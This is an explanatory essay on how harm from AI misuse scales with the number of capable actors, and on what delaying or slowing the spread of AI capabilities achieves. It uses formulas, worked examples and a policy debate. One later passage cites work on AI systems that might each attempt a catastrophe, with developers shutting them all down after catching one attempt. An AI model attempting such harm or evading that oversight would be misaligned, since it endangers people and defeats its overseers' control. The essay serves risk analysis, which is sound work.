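# First-attacker and per-actor models of AI misuse, and what slowing the spread of AI buys

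## How misuse risk can depend on who has a capability

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as to help build a weapon, break into computers or defraud people. Governments and AI companies try to limit misuse partly by controlling who gets the most capable systems. These controls are seldom permanent, so they mainly delay access. The value of that delay depends on how the harm grows as more people become able to cause it.

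If one group makes and releases a pathogen that spreads easily from person to person, the death toll depends little on how many other groups could have done the same. If a second group released the same pathogen a year later, most people would already have caught it, or vaccines would be available. Harm from online fraud, by contrast, grows with the number of fraudsters. One fraudster who writes messages with an AI model can reach only so many people and will rob only some of them, and a second with the same model finds further victims. A thousand fraudsters do roughly a thousand times the damage, at least until they start competing for the same targets.

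The pathogen has a *first-attacker structure*, meaning that the first successful attack causes nearly all the harm. Fraud has a *per-actor structure*, meaning that expected harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of capable actors and how long they have the capability. A *capable actor* is any person, group or state that could carry out a given kind of attack if it chose to, and one capable actor having the capability for one month is one *actor-month*. The technology involved does not determine which structure applies. A poison, or a germ that does not spread between people, would behave more like fraud than like a pandemic.

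These labels describe how harm accumulates. They are not standard terms, and most writers on AI misuse assume one structure without naming it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that where many people have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says something similar after a rough history of how many people one attacker could hurt: perhaps 5 with a rock, 100 with a bomb, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945.

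Neither passage quite describes the first-attacker structure, though both sound like it. Even if one attack would be terrible, a second could still add a lot of harm. A bomb that destroys one city leaves the others standing, and the next bomb can destroy another. The first-attacker structure holds only if the first success destroys most of what there is to lose, or provokes a reaction so strong that nobody can repeat it.

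The philosopher Nick Bostrom already described scenarios of both kinds in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly bring devastation unless the world greatly strengthened its policing or global governance. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would each destroy a city, though no single bomber would end civilisation. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year of work, and a single release kills billions. Bostrom classes both as the same type of vulnerability because both end in ruin. In another scenario, "worse global warming", very many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience.

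Bostrom also distinguished state risks from step risks, a contrast that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes with a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. This distinction matches the two structures of misuse only loosely. An asteroid strike is a one-time catastrophe, but its cumulative probability grows each year, and the same can be true of a first attack.

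### Why a dangerous capability spreads

The choice between these structures matters mainly because a dangerous capability does not stay with the company that first built it. It spreads mostly because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training a program to classify a standard collection of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Costs fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar every year and better algorithms need less computation for the same result.

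Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. Under the *access effect*, the price of a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys a better model. In their example, the largest investors in computing are the first to get a hypothetical "Capability X". Companies with mid-sized budgets train their own version later, and eventually individuals and small research groups can too, but by then the large investors have more capable models.

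That ordering is reassuring in one respect, because the first holders of a dangerous capability are few, rich and easy to find. But its boldest assumption is that actors use only the models they train themselves. When a developer publishes an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the capability spreads from the richest group to everyone who can run the model, and no one can recall it. Dangerous capabilities also don't always begin with the biggest spenders. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about a thousandth as much computation as training GPT-3, and similar tools could matter for biological weapons.

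Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes rules aimed at the *frontier*, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, from rules aimed at a *fixed capability*, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Frontier systems keep getting more expensive, so rules about them concern only a handful of companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed capability gets cheaper from the day somebody first achieves it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner writes that anyone trying to contain one is "in for a bad time". She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

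How long inspectors have depends on how fast the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that this cost falls about a thousandfold in five years. Misuse of the kinds discussed here nearly always requires a fixed level of capability. For example, a terrorist who wants a known pathogen needs only a model that is good enough for that task, not the best in the world.

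The performance effect helps defenders somewhat, because the leading developers always have stronger models than the attackers who trail them and can use those models for defence. How much this helps varies by field. Defenders can use a strong model to look for the software flaws that attackers would exploit with a weaker one. But Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

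### A later start and slower spread

*Diffusion* is the spread of a fixed AI capability from its first holders to more actors. The number of actors with the capability forms a rising curve over time. A policy can change that curve in quite different ways, all of which are called "delay."

Suppose that ten actors a month would gain some capability from January onwards, so that 120 would have it by the end of December. With a *later start*, the only developer able to build the system waits six months, so nobody has the capability until July and 60 actors have it at the end of the year. With *slower spread*, the developer goes ahead in January but screens its customers, which halves the number who gain the capability each month. Again, 60 actors have it at the end of the year, but the first of them got it in January.

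A person counting heads in December could not tell these policies apart. A person worried about the first attack certainly could, because screening leaves 30 actors capable by the end of June and waiting leaves none. The comparison turns round later on. After two years there would have been 240 capable actors with no policy at all; the later start leaves 180 and the slower spread 120. (The figures are invented, and real diffusion does not run in straight lines.)

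Slower spread can still delay first-attacker harms, because most capable actors never attack anyone. If each has only a small chance of attacking successfully in a given month (its *attack rate*), then having fewer capable actors lengthens the expected wait for the first attack. Slower spread fails when someone both able and eager to attack is among the first to get the capability.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the release of an AI system, starting from the observation that withholding it delays only those who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. *Sophisticated* attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, may steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. *Opportunistic* attackers wait until access is easy. A company that withholds a model may therefore think it is postponing the date when anyone first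 has the capability, when it is instead slowing the capability's spread across the world, and the most determined attackers are among the least delayed.

### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, takes the strictest position in the policy debate. They want to treat dangerous AI capabilities much as governments treat fissile material. States would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would keep model weights from rogue actors, and safeguards would stop those actors from getting dangerous help from the models they can access. They argue that several lines of defence are necessary because terrorists using AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale.

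This argument depends on the first-attacker structure, or at least on single attacks so bad that even one would be unacceptable. It also depends on a pessimistic view of defence. The *defence date* is the date by which protection has made an attack largely ineffective. If that date is three years away, restrictions have to last three years. Indefinite restrictions make sense only where defence never catches up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do think that attackers have the advantage in important cases, since an attacker may need only one weakness that the defenders missed.

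Nonproliferation is most urgent when a single attack matters most, but that is also when a leaky barrier helps least, because one determined group that gets through can do nearly all the damage. A leaky barrier works fairly well against fraud, because keeping out half the swindlers prevents roughly half the losses.

Toner accepts nearly all of the premises. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that "even a single attack could be catastrophic". But she rejects the conclusion that only hardcore nonproliferation can manage the danger, because she expects efforts to stop the spread of any given capability to grow more invasive and less effective every year. She proposes instead to use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between seeing a dangerous capability coming and its becoming widely available. During that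 time governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand screening of synthetic DNA orders, or help power companies rework their security. Better forecasting and testing lengthen the buffer by identifying dangerous capabilities earlier. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new models private for a while, also lengthen it by delaying wide availability, and Toner supports them.

Restrictions that delay the end of Toner's buffer do so by slowing a capability's spread, and whether they protect anyone from a first-attacker harm depends on who has the capability early. The buffer ends when the capability becomes widely available, but the danger begins sooner, when the first actor willing to attack becomes capable. If the early holders are a few AI companies and their vetted customers, little may happen in between. If someone steals the model from one of them, most of the buffer could vanish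 overnight. The defences also have to be ready in time, because a pandemic delayed by two years would do much the same harm if stockpiles were still empty. Under a per-actor structure, even a half-finished defence programme helps, because each hospital that fixes its network is one fewer victim. Toner writes that she does not much like our chances if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once.

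The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put still less weight on restriction. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Real enforcement would require licensing model releases and restricting open-weight models. If a technical breakthrough then made training much cheaper, a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more damage. They accept that restricting access can help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare, but argue that the main effort should go into *resilience*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a society's ability to withstand shocks, recover from them and adapt.

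Their best evidence is the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Society responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding software flaws were free to everyone, including attackers, and ended up mostly helping defenders. This is a good precedent for per-actor harms, because there were many attacks, each was survivable, and defenders learned from the early ones how to stop later ones. With a first-attacker harm, defenders would have no survivable early attacks to learn from.

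*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which is prepared in advance. Either can work against fraud, but in an engineered pandemic only measures in place before the release prevent much of the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan propose some such measures for biology, where an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical know-how. Their proposals include better screening of synthetic biology orders and asking trusted experts to probe the controls for gaps. Resilience can therefore counter a first-attacker threat, but it has to work the first time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that present efforts are uneven and largely untested.

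Kembery's dissertation comes closest to an explicit per-actor view. It uses the nuclear bomb as its main metaphor, but Kembery ends by suggesting that AI proliferation is closer to climate change, in which the actions of self-interested individuals compound and gradually add risk. If so, no single actor is decisive, and keeping any one of them from a dangerous capability is a small gain, like avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions. The comparison suits fraud better than terrorism, because people burn fuel and commit fraud for ordinary reasons, whereas hardly anyone wants to start a plague. Kembery also argues that slowing the spread of a leaked technique by days or even hours can determine whether a patch arrives before serious harm occurs. That holds where the remedy is a software update, which can be released within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer.

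## The mathematics of delay under each structure

A later start and slower spread both reduce the time that capable actors have a capability before society can protect itself. A small model shows how much harm this prevents under each structure.

Let N(t) be the number of capable actors t months after the first actor gains the capability, and let D be the defence date, counted in months from the same moment. M, the number of actor-months up to D, is the area under N(t) between 0 and D. The model excludes everything after D.

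Suppose that 100 more actors gain the capability every month and that the defence takes 24 months. By the defence date, 2,400 actors have the capability. They have had it for 12 months on average, so M is 2,400 × 12, or 28,800 actor-months (N(t) = 100t and M = 100D²/2). If screening halves the spread to 50 actors a month, M falls to 14,400. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

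### Expected harm

Under a per-actor structure, harm averages h per actor-month, so the total is hM. If h is $1 million, the total in the example is $28.8 billion. Halving the spread reduces it to $14.4 billion.

Calculating the expected loss from a first-attacker harm takes one more step, because the loss depends on whether anybody succeeds at all. Let q be each capable actor's monthly attack rate. In a very short interval dt, the chance that nobody succeeds is 1 − qN(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together for every interval up to the defence date gives exp(−qM), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − exp(−qM). If the catastrophe causes a loss L, the expected loss is L(1 − exp(−qM)).

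Economists and risk analysts use the same formula wherever one event is enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which is about humans losing control of AI, gives a simple case: a danger of 0.01 a month lasting a year adds up to 0.12, and 1 − exp(−0.12) is about 11 per cent. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) derives the formula for companies that all rely on one software service. Incidents arrive at random, each has some chance of disrupting the service for everyone, and one disruption does all the damage. That derivation also shows that an attack rate is really a product: how often an actor tries, times the chance that a try succeeds. Data on past plots bear mostly on the second factor. (For instance, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts 89 biological plots with an apparent intent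 to release an agent, of which 23 led to actual use.)

The quantity qM is the expected number of successful attacks if attacks could continue after the first success. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a model of states that secretly try to build a bomb, reports both the expected number of undetected attempts and the probability of at least one. Per-actor harm is proportional to the expected number, and first-attacker harm to the probability of at least one. When qM is small, the two are almost the same because a second success is very unlikely.

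### The value of removing one actor-month

Removing one actor-month saves h under a per-actor structure, no matter how many others remain. Under a first-attacker structure, it saves L·q·exp(−qM), the derivative of the expected loss with respect to M.

Removing an actor-month prevents the catastrophe only if that actor would have succeeded in that month, which has probability q, and nobody else would have succeeded before the defence date, which has probability exp(−qM). When qM is 0.1, the second probability is 90 per cent, so removing the actor-month is worth nearly as much as it would be if harms added up. The second probability falls to 37 per cent when qM is 1 and to 5 per cent when qM is 3. Delay is therefore worth nearly the same under both structures while the expected number of attacks, qM, is well below one, but much less under the first-attacker structure once qM passes about one.

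Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and q is one in a million per month. Each actor-month then carries $1 million of expected harm, as in the fraud case. Halving the spread cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent and the expected loss from $28.4 billion to $14.3 billion. For fraud, the expected loss falls from $28.8 billion to $14.4 billion. These figures are so close that the distinction between the two structures would not matter to a choice of policy based on them.

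If q is 0.001 instead, each actor-month is a thousand times as dangerous, but removing one is worth about three hundredths of a cent because somebody else is almost sure to attack anyway. Halving the spread leaves the chance of catastrophe near 100 per cent.

| Attack rate q, per month | Expected attacks, qM | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with half the spread | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
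| 0.000001 | 0.03 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.00001 | 0.29 | 25.0% | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.9 | 94.4% | 76.3% | 18.1 |
| 0.001 | 28.8 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Slowing the spread of AI helps most when attackers are moderately common. When they are very rare, there is little risk to remove, and when they are very common, enough remain to cause the catastrophe anyway. For a first-attacker harm of this kind, halving M lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 25 percentage points, from 75 to 50 per cent. This happens when qM is 1.39 (twice the natural logarithm of 2), which in the example means an attack rate of about 0.00005.

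An analyst can tell which row of the table applies from the product of N and q alone, because only the product enters the formula. For fraud, a count of attacks supplies that product. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero, which is weak evidence of how small the product is. If 28,800 actor-months pass without an attack, a rate of 0.001 attacks per actor-month is ruled out. But a rate of 0.00001 would produce the same record 75 per cent of the time, and a rate of 0.000001 would produce it 97 per cent of the time.

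Laboratory tests of AI models can't fill that gap. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into plausibility (whether a system can do the harmful task at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether anyone actually uses it that way). Tests before release address only the first two, which bear mainly on how many people become capable. The attack rate belongs to the third, where investigators look at who misuses a system, for what and how often. Guesses about misuse can be badly wrong, as an example from Goldstein and Sastry shows. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but criminals used encryption to hide instead.

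### Which months a delay removes

If the spread starts one month later and the defence date stays fixed, the capability spreads for 23 months instead of 24, and M falls from 28,800 to 26,450 actor-months. The reduction of 2,350 equals the number of actor-months in the last month before the defence under the original schedule. It is much larger than the 50 actor-months in the first month, when hardly anyone has the capability, because every actor starts a month later and those who would have joined in the final month never get to use the capability while it still works.

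At $1 million per actor-month, starting one month later saves $2.35 billion. Getting the defence ready a month sooner saves the same amount, because only the gap between first access and defence counts. A later start therefore saves nothing if it delays defenders as much as attackers. That could easily happen in computer security, where defenders want the strongest models to find flaws in their own software. An article on the security site Lawfare recommends managed access, in which chosen defenders get a model before everyone else, because it gives them time to find and fix flaws and distribute patches before the capability spreads to attackers. In the mathematical model, this delays the attackers' curve without delaying D. The article acknowledges that everyone else also gets the new model's benefits later.

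Halving the spread in the example removes as many actor-months as starting about seven months later. The two policies are therefore equally good against fraud, and they leave the same chance of a first attack before the defence date. But they affect the timing of that attack differently, and the difference is large at high attack rates. With q at 0.001 and the original spread, the mean wait for the first attack is 4.0 months. Halving the spread lengthens it only to 5.6 months, because when the number of actors rises steadily, the wait grows with the square root of the factor by which spread is cut. Starting seven months later moves the expected attack to month 11. Neither policy prevents the attack, but the later start gives defenders a better chance if they can work faster.

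In the limiting case, the first holder attacks at once, so slower spread has no benefit. A later start prevents the catastrophe only if the defence is ready by the new start date. If the defence will be ready 24 months after the original start date, a 24-month delay avoids the catastrophe, while a 23-month delay only postpones it by 23 months. Those 23 months may well be worth having for their own sake.

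In practice nobody knows the defence date in advance, so the expected benefit of delay rises gradually instead of all at once. Suppose the defence is equally likely to be ready at any point between 12 and 36 months after the capability would otherwise have appeared. A six-month delay still achieves nothing against an immediate attacker. An 18-month delay has a 25 per cent chance of lasting until the defence is ready, and each further month, up to month 36, adds about four percentage points. A short delay can be useless even where a long one would be very valuable, which is never true of fraud. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later, so a defence that takes two years to build has little time to spare.

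### If no defence date ever comes

Some attacks may never have a good defence. M then grows without limit, and the two structures come apart completely.

Fraud continues indefinitely, so a delay prevents a fixed amount of harm while the total keeps growing. If the number of capable actors levels off at 2,400, starting one month later prevents 2,400 actor-months of fraud in all, which saves $2.4 billion. Taking 48 months instead of 24 to reach that ceiling saves $28.8 billion. In both cases, losses then continue at the same rate as they would have without the delay.

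For a first-attacker harm, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, exp(−qM), falls towards zero in the long run unless attack rates decline quickly enough to keep qM finite. Delay only postpones the catastrophe, but it can do so for a long time, and which policy gains more time depends on q. If q is one in a million and 100 new actors join every month indefinitely, the mean wait is 125 months. Halving the rate of new actors to 50 a month raises the wait to 177 months, a gain of more than four years, while starting seven months later gains seven months. At q = 0.001, halving the rate gains only 1.6 months, while the later start still gains seven. The two policies gain the same amount of time when q is about 0.000055.

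Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled this situation to help explain why astronomers find no other civilisations. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is each one's chance of doing so in a given year. Civilisation ends with the first success, so its chance of lasting y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). The exponent Ey is the number of entity-years, the annual version of M, and for small P the expression is very close to exp(−PEy). The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP), and the mean is no more than 1/(EP).

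To estimate roughly how large E might become, Sotos counted the scientists who publish on genetic techniques and found about 180,000 author names that appeared on five or more such papers between 2008 and 2015. If new tools gave 10,000 people the power to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, civilisation would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years and a median survival time of 700 years. If E grew by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

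In the basic model, the number of capable actors, E, is constant, and halving it doubles the expected survival time. In the worked example, where the number grows, halving the rate at which actors join lengthens the wait by only 41 per cent. Most talk of slowing diffusion is about slowing this growth rather than capping the number of capable actors.

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that a defence invented during those centuries would end the threat. The best is that attacks come in series. A vaccine stops only one pathogen, and if another becomes possible before the vaccine is in use, the danger continues without a break. In the terms used here, the threat as a whole has no defence date, even though each attack has one. Sotos adds that after inventing a remedy, someone must also test it, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold.

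Still, E reflects defence as well as offence, and Sotos describes better defences as a straightforward, if difficult, way to reduce it. The model's long survival times hold only if E and P stay constant for centuries, which Sotos concedes is unlikely, so it would be odd to read the 700 years as a forecast.

### One attacker among many

The best-known many-actor formula concerns well-meaning agents. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents that can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent acts if it judges the step to be good for the world. These judgements contain random errors, so each agent has some probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. If the step is harmful, the chance that at least one of n agents takes it is 1 − (1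 − p)^n.

The chance that someone acts rises quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly acts 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that this chance tends to 1 as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

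For small p the formula is nearly 1 − exp(−pn), the same form as before, except that n is the number of actors instead of actor-months. Each actor decides once whether to misuse the capability, so having it for longer adds no risk. If misuse worked this way, a later start would be worth somewhat less than under the monthly rate. In the example, a one-month delay removes 100 of the 2,400 actors, about 4 per cent, but 8 per cent of the actor-months. Halving the spread halves both. The monthly rate better describes people with a grudge who might act on it at any time, while a group that acquires a capability in order to use it is closer to the single decision.

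The curse fits the spread of a dangerous capability better than its use. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Developers who could each release an open-weight model are in much the same position. The one most optimistic about the consequences determines when everyone else first gets access, so delaying access requires all of them to hold back.

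Well-meaning agents can correct for this. Bostrom and colleagues show that an agent who takes the others into account should demand stronger evidence before acting, and that the larger the group, the stronger the evidence should be. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, stresses that the curse arises when agents overlook their own fallibility, so not every group suffers from it. So p can fall as n rises. A terrorist wants the harm and has no reason to make this correction, so the uncorrected formula is the more natural starting point for malicious actors.

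All of these models treat capable actors as interchangeable. Sandberg and Nelson drop that assumption in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), where they compare the biological risk from the many weak actors with the risk from the few strong ones. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of independent steps, from forming the intent to causing the outbreak. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. They find that if an attack happens, the attacker was probably powerful.

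Small disadvantages multiply across steps. If a strong actor passes each step 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent, the strong actor is 59,049 times as likely to complete five steps. With a thousand weak actors for every strong one, the strong actor is still about 59 times as likely to be the culprit as all the weak ones together. Over three steps its advantage is only 729 to one, so the culprit is more likely to be one of the weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson find the same reversal in their model when the number of steps falls. This reversal is the main reason to worry about a technology that removes steps, as AI might.

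If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely decides who can attack. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is in fact enormously harder than the others: finding out whether a newly designed organism will actually spread. How well a pathogen spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, so neither genetic design nor an arbitrarily clever AI can predict it without real-world data, and animal experiments are a poor substitute. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could make a novel agent with global consequences. (Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, and describes them as having found that weak actors make up most of the danger. Their abstract reports nearly the opposite, so the two are closer than Montague suggests.)

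By contrast, the EA Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Most of the risk would then come from numerous, poorly resourced actors. The dispute matters for delay because slower spread mainly keeps out actors of this kind. If Montague is right, there might be only five actors who matter, or 120 actor-months over two years, and screening an AI company's customers would remove few of those. If the post is right, nearly all of the 28,800 actor-months matter, and screening would address most of the risk. Montague's argument is strongest for new organisms. It applies less to known ones, which have already been tested in nature, though Montague replies that known diseases face existing vaccines and health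 services experienced in treating them.

### When actors are not independent

All these formulas multiply the actors' chances together, which is valid only if one actor's success or failure is independent of another's. This is almost by definition untrue of capable actors who use the same AI model. If the model gives them all the same flawed instructions, they all fail, and if the instructions work, many succeed.

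Under this kind of shared uncertainty, an analyst should average the chances of catastrophe that the possible attack rates produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose the analyst thinks the four rates in the table are equally likely. Averaging the chances gives 55.6 per cent at full spread and 47.8 per cent at half, a saving of nearly eight percentage points. Averaging the rates gives about 0.00028, and putting that into the formula gives 99.97 per cent at full spread and 98.2 per cent at half. The saving is then less than two points, which makes slower spread look almost pointless. This second method goes wrong because the highest rate dominates the average, even though the analyst thinks it only 25 per cent likely.

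Sotos writes that any variation in P around its mean makes survival less likely. This is correct for known differences between actors, because if one is certain to attack, an attack will happen even if the rest are harmless. Uncertainty about a rate that all actors share has the opposite effect, so the independent formula overstates the danger. The formula also understates how much slower spread can help when the average rate is high.

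Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the working paper that real agents probably have information that is not independent, and that including this would make their model far more complex. One of their examples shows a different form of dependence. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell no one, but he changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb. A war gives every physicist the same new reason to change their mind at the same moment. When attack rates jump together like this, the value of a delay depends on whether it covers the years when the rates are high, which can't be seen from an average rate.

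Failed attempts also create dependence, because people notice them. *Safety Cases* (2024), which is about how developers could show that an AI system is safe, rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for a group of AI systems that might each attempt a catastrophe, because developers who catch one attempt can react before the next. If they shut down all the systems the first time they catch an attempt, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before any has been caught.

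Suppose that human attackers faced a response like that. Let each capable actor make an attempt with a probability of 1 per cent a month, and let one attempt in ten succeed. The attack rate is 0.001, and under the independent formula a catastrophe is practically certain. If instead the first attempt, successful or not, leads to measures that stop all later ones, the chance is 10 per cent. Halving the spread leaves the chance at 10 per cent, because someone will still make a first attempt. Lowering the odds that the first attempt succeeds then reduces the risk far more than reducing the number of people who might make it. Total shutdown is realistic for a developer's own systems and much less so for the public, but a failed attack could still prompt governments to tighten controls on materials.

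Attackers' behaviour can also change as the technology improves. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, states attempt to build a bomb at a baseline rate of 0.05 a year. The rate climbs as they gain an advantage, doubling at about 45 points on the model's scale and approaching four times the baseline above 80. So q can rise along with the technology that raises N. Publicity may have a similar effect if one attack inspires others to copy it. With either kind of feedback, a later start removes the last months before the defence date, which are even more dangerous than they would be from the rise in N alone.

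## Models that combine the two structures

Real misuse seldom fits either structure exactly. One attack may kill a thousand times as many people as another. The first attack changes what follows because both defenders and imitators learn from it. Some attackers can get around a restriction that stops others, and analysts rarely know the attack rate or even which structure applies. Some of these complications raise the value of a delay, and others lower it.

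### Attacks of very unequal size

For terrorism, the average harm h in the per-actor formula hides how much the death toll varies between attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Only 994 of them killed ten or more people. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, nearly six times as many as the next largest.

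Harms like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law to attacks with at least ten deaths, in which the frequency of attacks killing x people is proportional to x^(−α), with α about 2.4. The chance that such an attack kills at least x people is (x/10)^(−1.4), so each doubling of the death toll makes an attack about 2.6 times rarer. About one in 2,600 of these attacks would be at least as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York.

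If the 28,800 actor-months of the worked example lead to 1,000 severe attacks, the expected total is 35,000 deaths, because the average severe attack kills 35 people when α is 2.4. Halving the spread halves the number of attacks and the expected total, but the largest attack shrinks by less. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the expected size of the largest of n events grows as n^(1/(α−1)), which here is n^0.71. The largest of 1,000 attacks can be roughly estimated as the size that only one attack in 1,000 exceeds, which is about 1,390 deaths. The same estimate for 500 attacks is about 850 deaths, or 39 per cent lower.

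Someone who worries mainly about the worst attack, perhaps because hospitals can cope with many small ones, should therefore value slower spread a little less than the per-actor formula suggests. Measures that limit the damage of each attack do better on this score, since halving every death toll also halves the largest. AI may push in both directions at once. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack and compared four sources of added risk: more attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success and more damage per attack. None of the four played the key role. (They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.)

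The first-attacker formula also applies when the question is whether any attack will exceed a given size. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as the 2001 one on New York between 2012 and 2021. The power law put the chance at 94 per cent with 10,000 deadly attacks a year, 46 per cent with 2,000 and 12 per cent with 400. The first fivefold cut in attacks therefore lowers the chance by 48 percentage points, and the second by 34. Two other curves that fit the record about as well gave 19 and 31 per cent for 2,000 attacks a year. With all three curves, Clauset and Woodard treat attack sizes as independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which they consider reasonable for the whole world over a few decades but not over very long periods.

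A change of weapon would upset the forecast. In the same data, death tolls from unconventional weapons have heavier tails than those from guns, knives or explosives. But chemical and biological attacks were so rare that they had only a 2 per cent chance of causing a death toll like New York's over the forty years, compared with 37 per cent for explosives. If AI made biological attacks much more common, a forecast using an exponent fitted to the old mix of weapons would underestimate the largest attacks.

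When α is below 2, the power law has no finite average, and the largest event tends to dominate the total. Clauset and Woodard estimate an α of 1.93 for international attacks. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies of cyber losses that correspond to exponents of 1.6 to 1.7, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites a similar finding for deaths in pandemics. At an exponent of 1.65, halving the number of attacks cuts the typical largest loss by about two thirds, which seems to favor slowing the spread. But with an exponent this low, nobody can estimate h from past losses, because the next large loss may exceed all the earlier ones combined.

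An attack cannot kill more people than exist, so any real distribution of deaths has an upper limit. A pathogen that can reach nearly everyone hits that limit with its first release, and a very heavy tail then turns into the first-attacker structure.

### What happens after the first attack

Many harms fall between the two pure structures, because the first attack leaves a lot that later attacks could still damage but also prompts a reaction. For example, a criminal group breaks into companies through a software flaw, somebody notices, and defenders take some time to fix the flaw.

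In the worked example with an attack rate of 0.001 and a harm that attackers can repeat, there will be 28.8 attacks before the defence date if nobody reacts. The first comes after 4.0 months on average. If defenders close the weakness three months after the first attack, attackers manage about 1.6 more in the meantime, or 2.6 in all. Halving the spread would prevent 14.4 attacks if nobody reacted, but with this reaction it prevents only about 0.6, lowering the total to 2.1. Halving the reaction time to six weeks instead lowers the total to 1.7.

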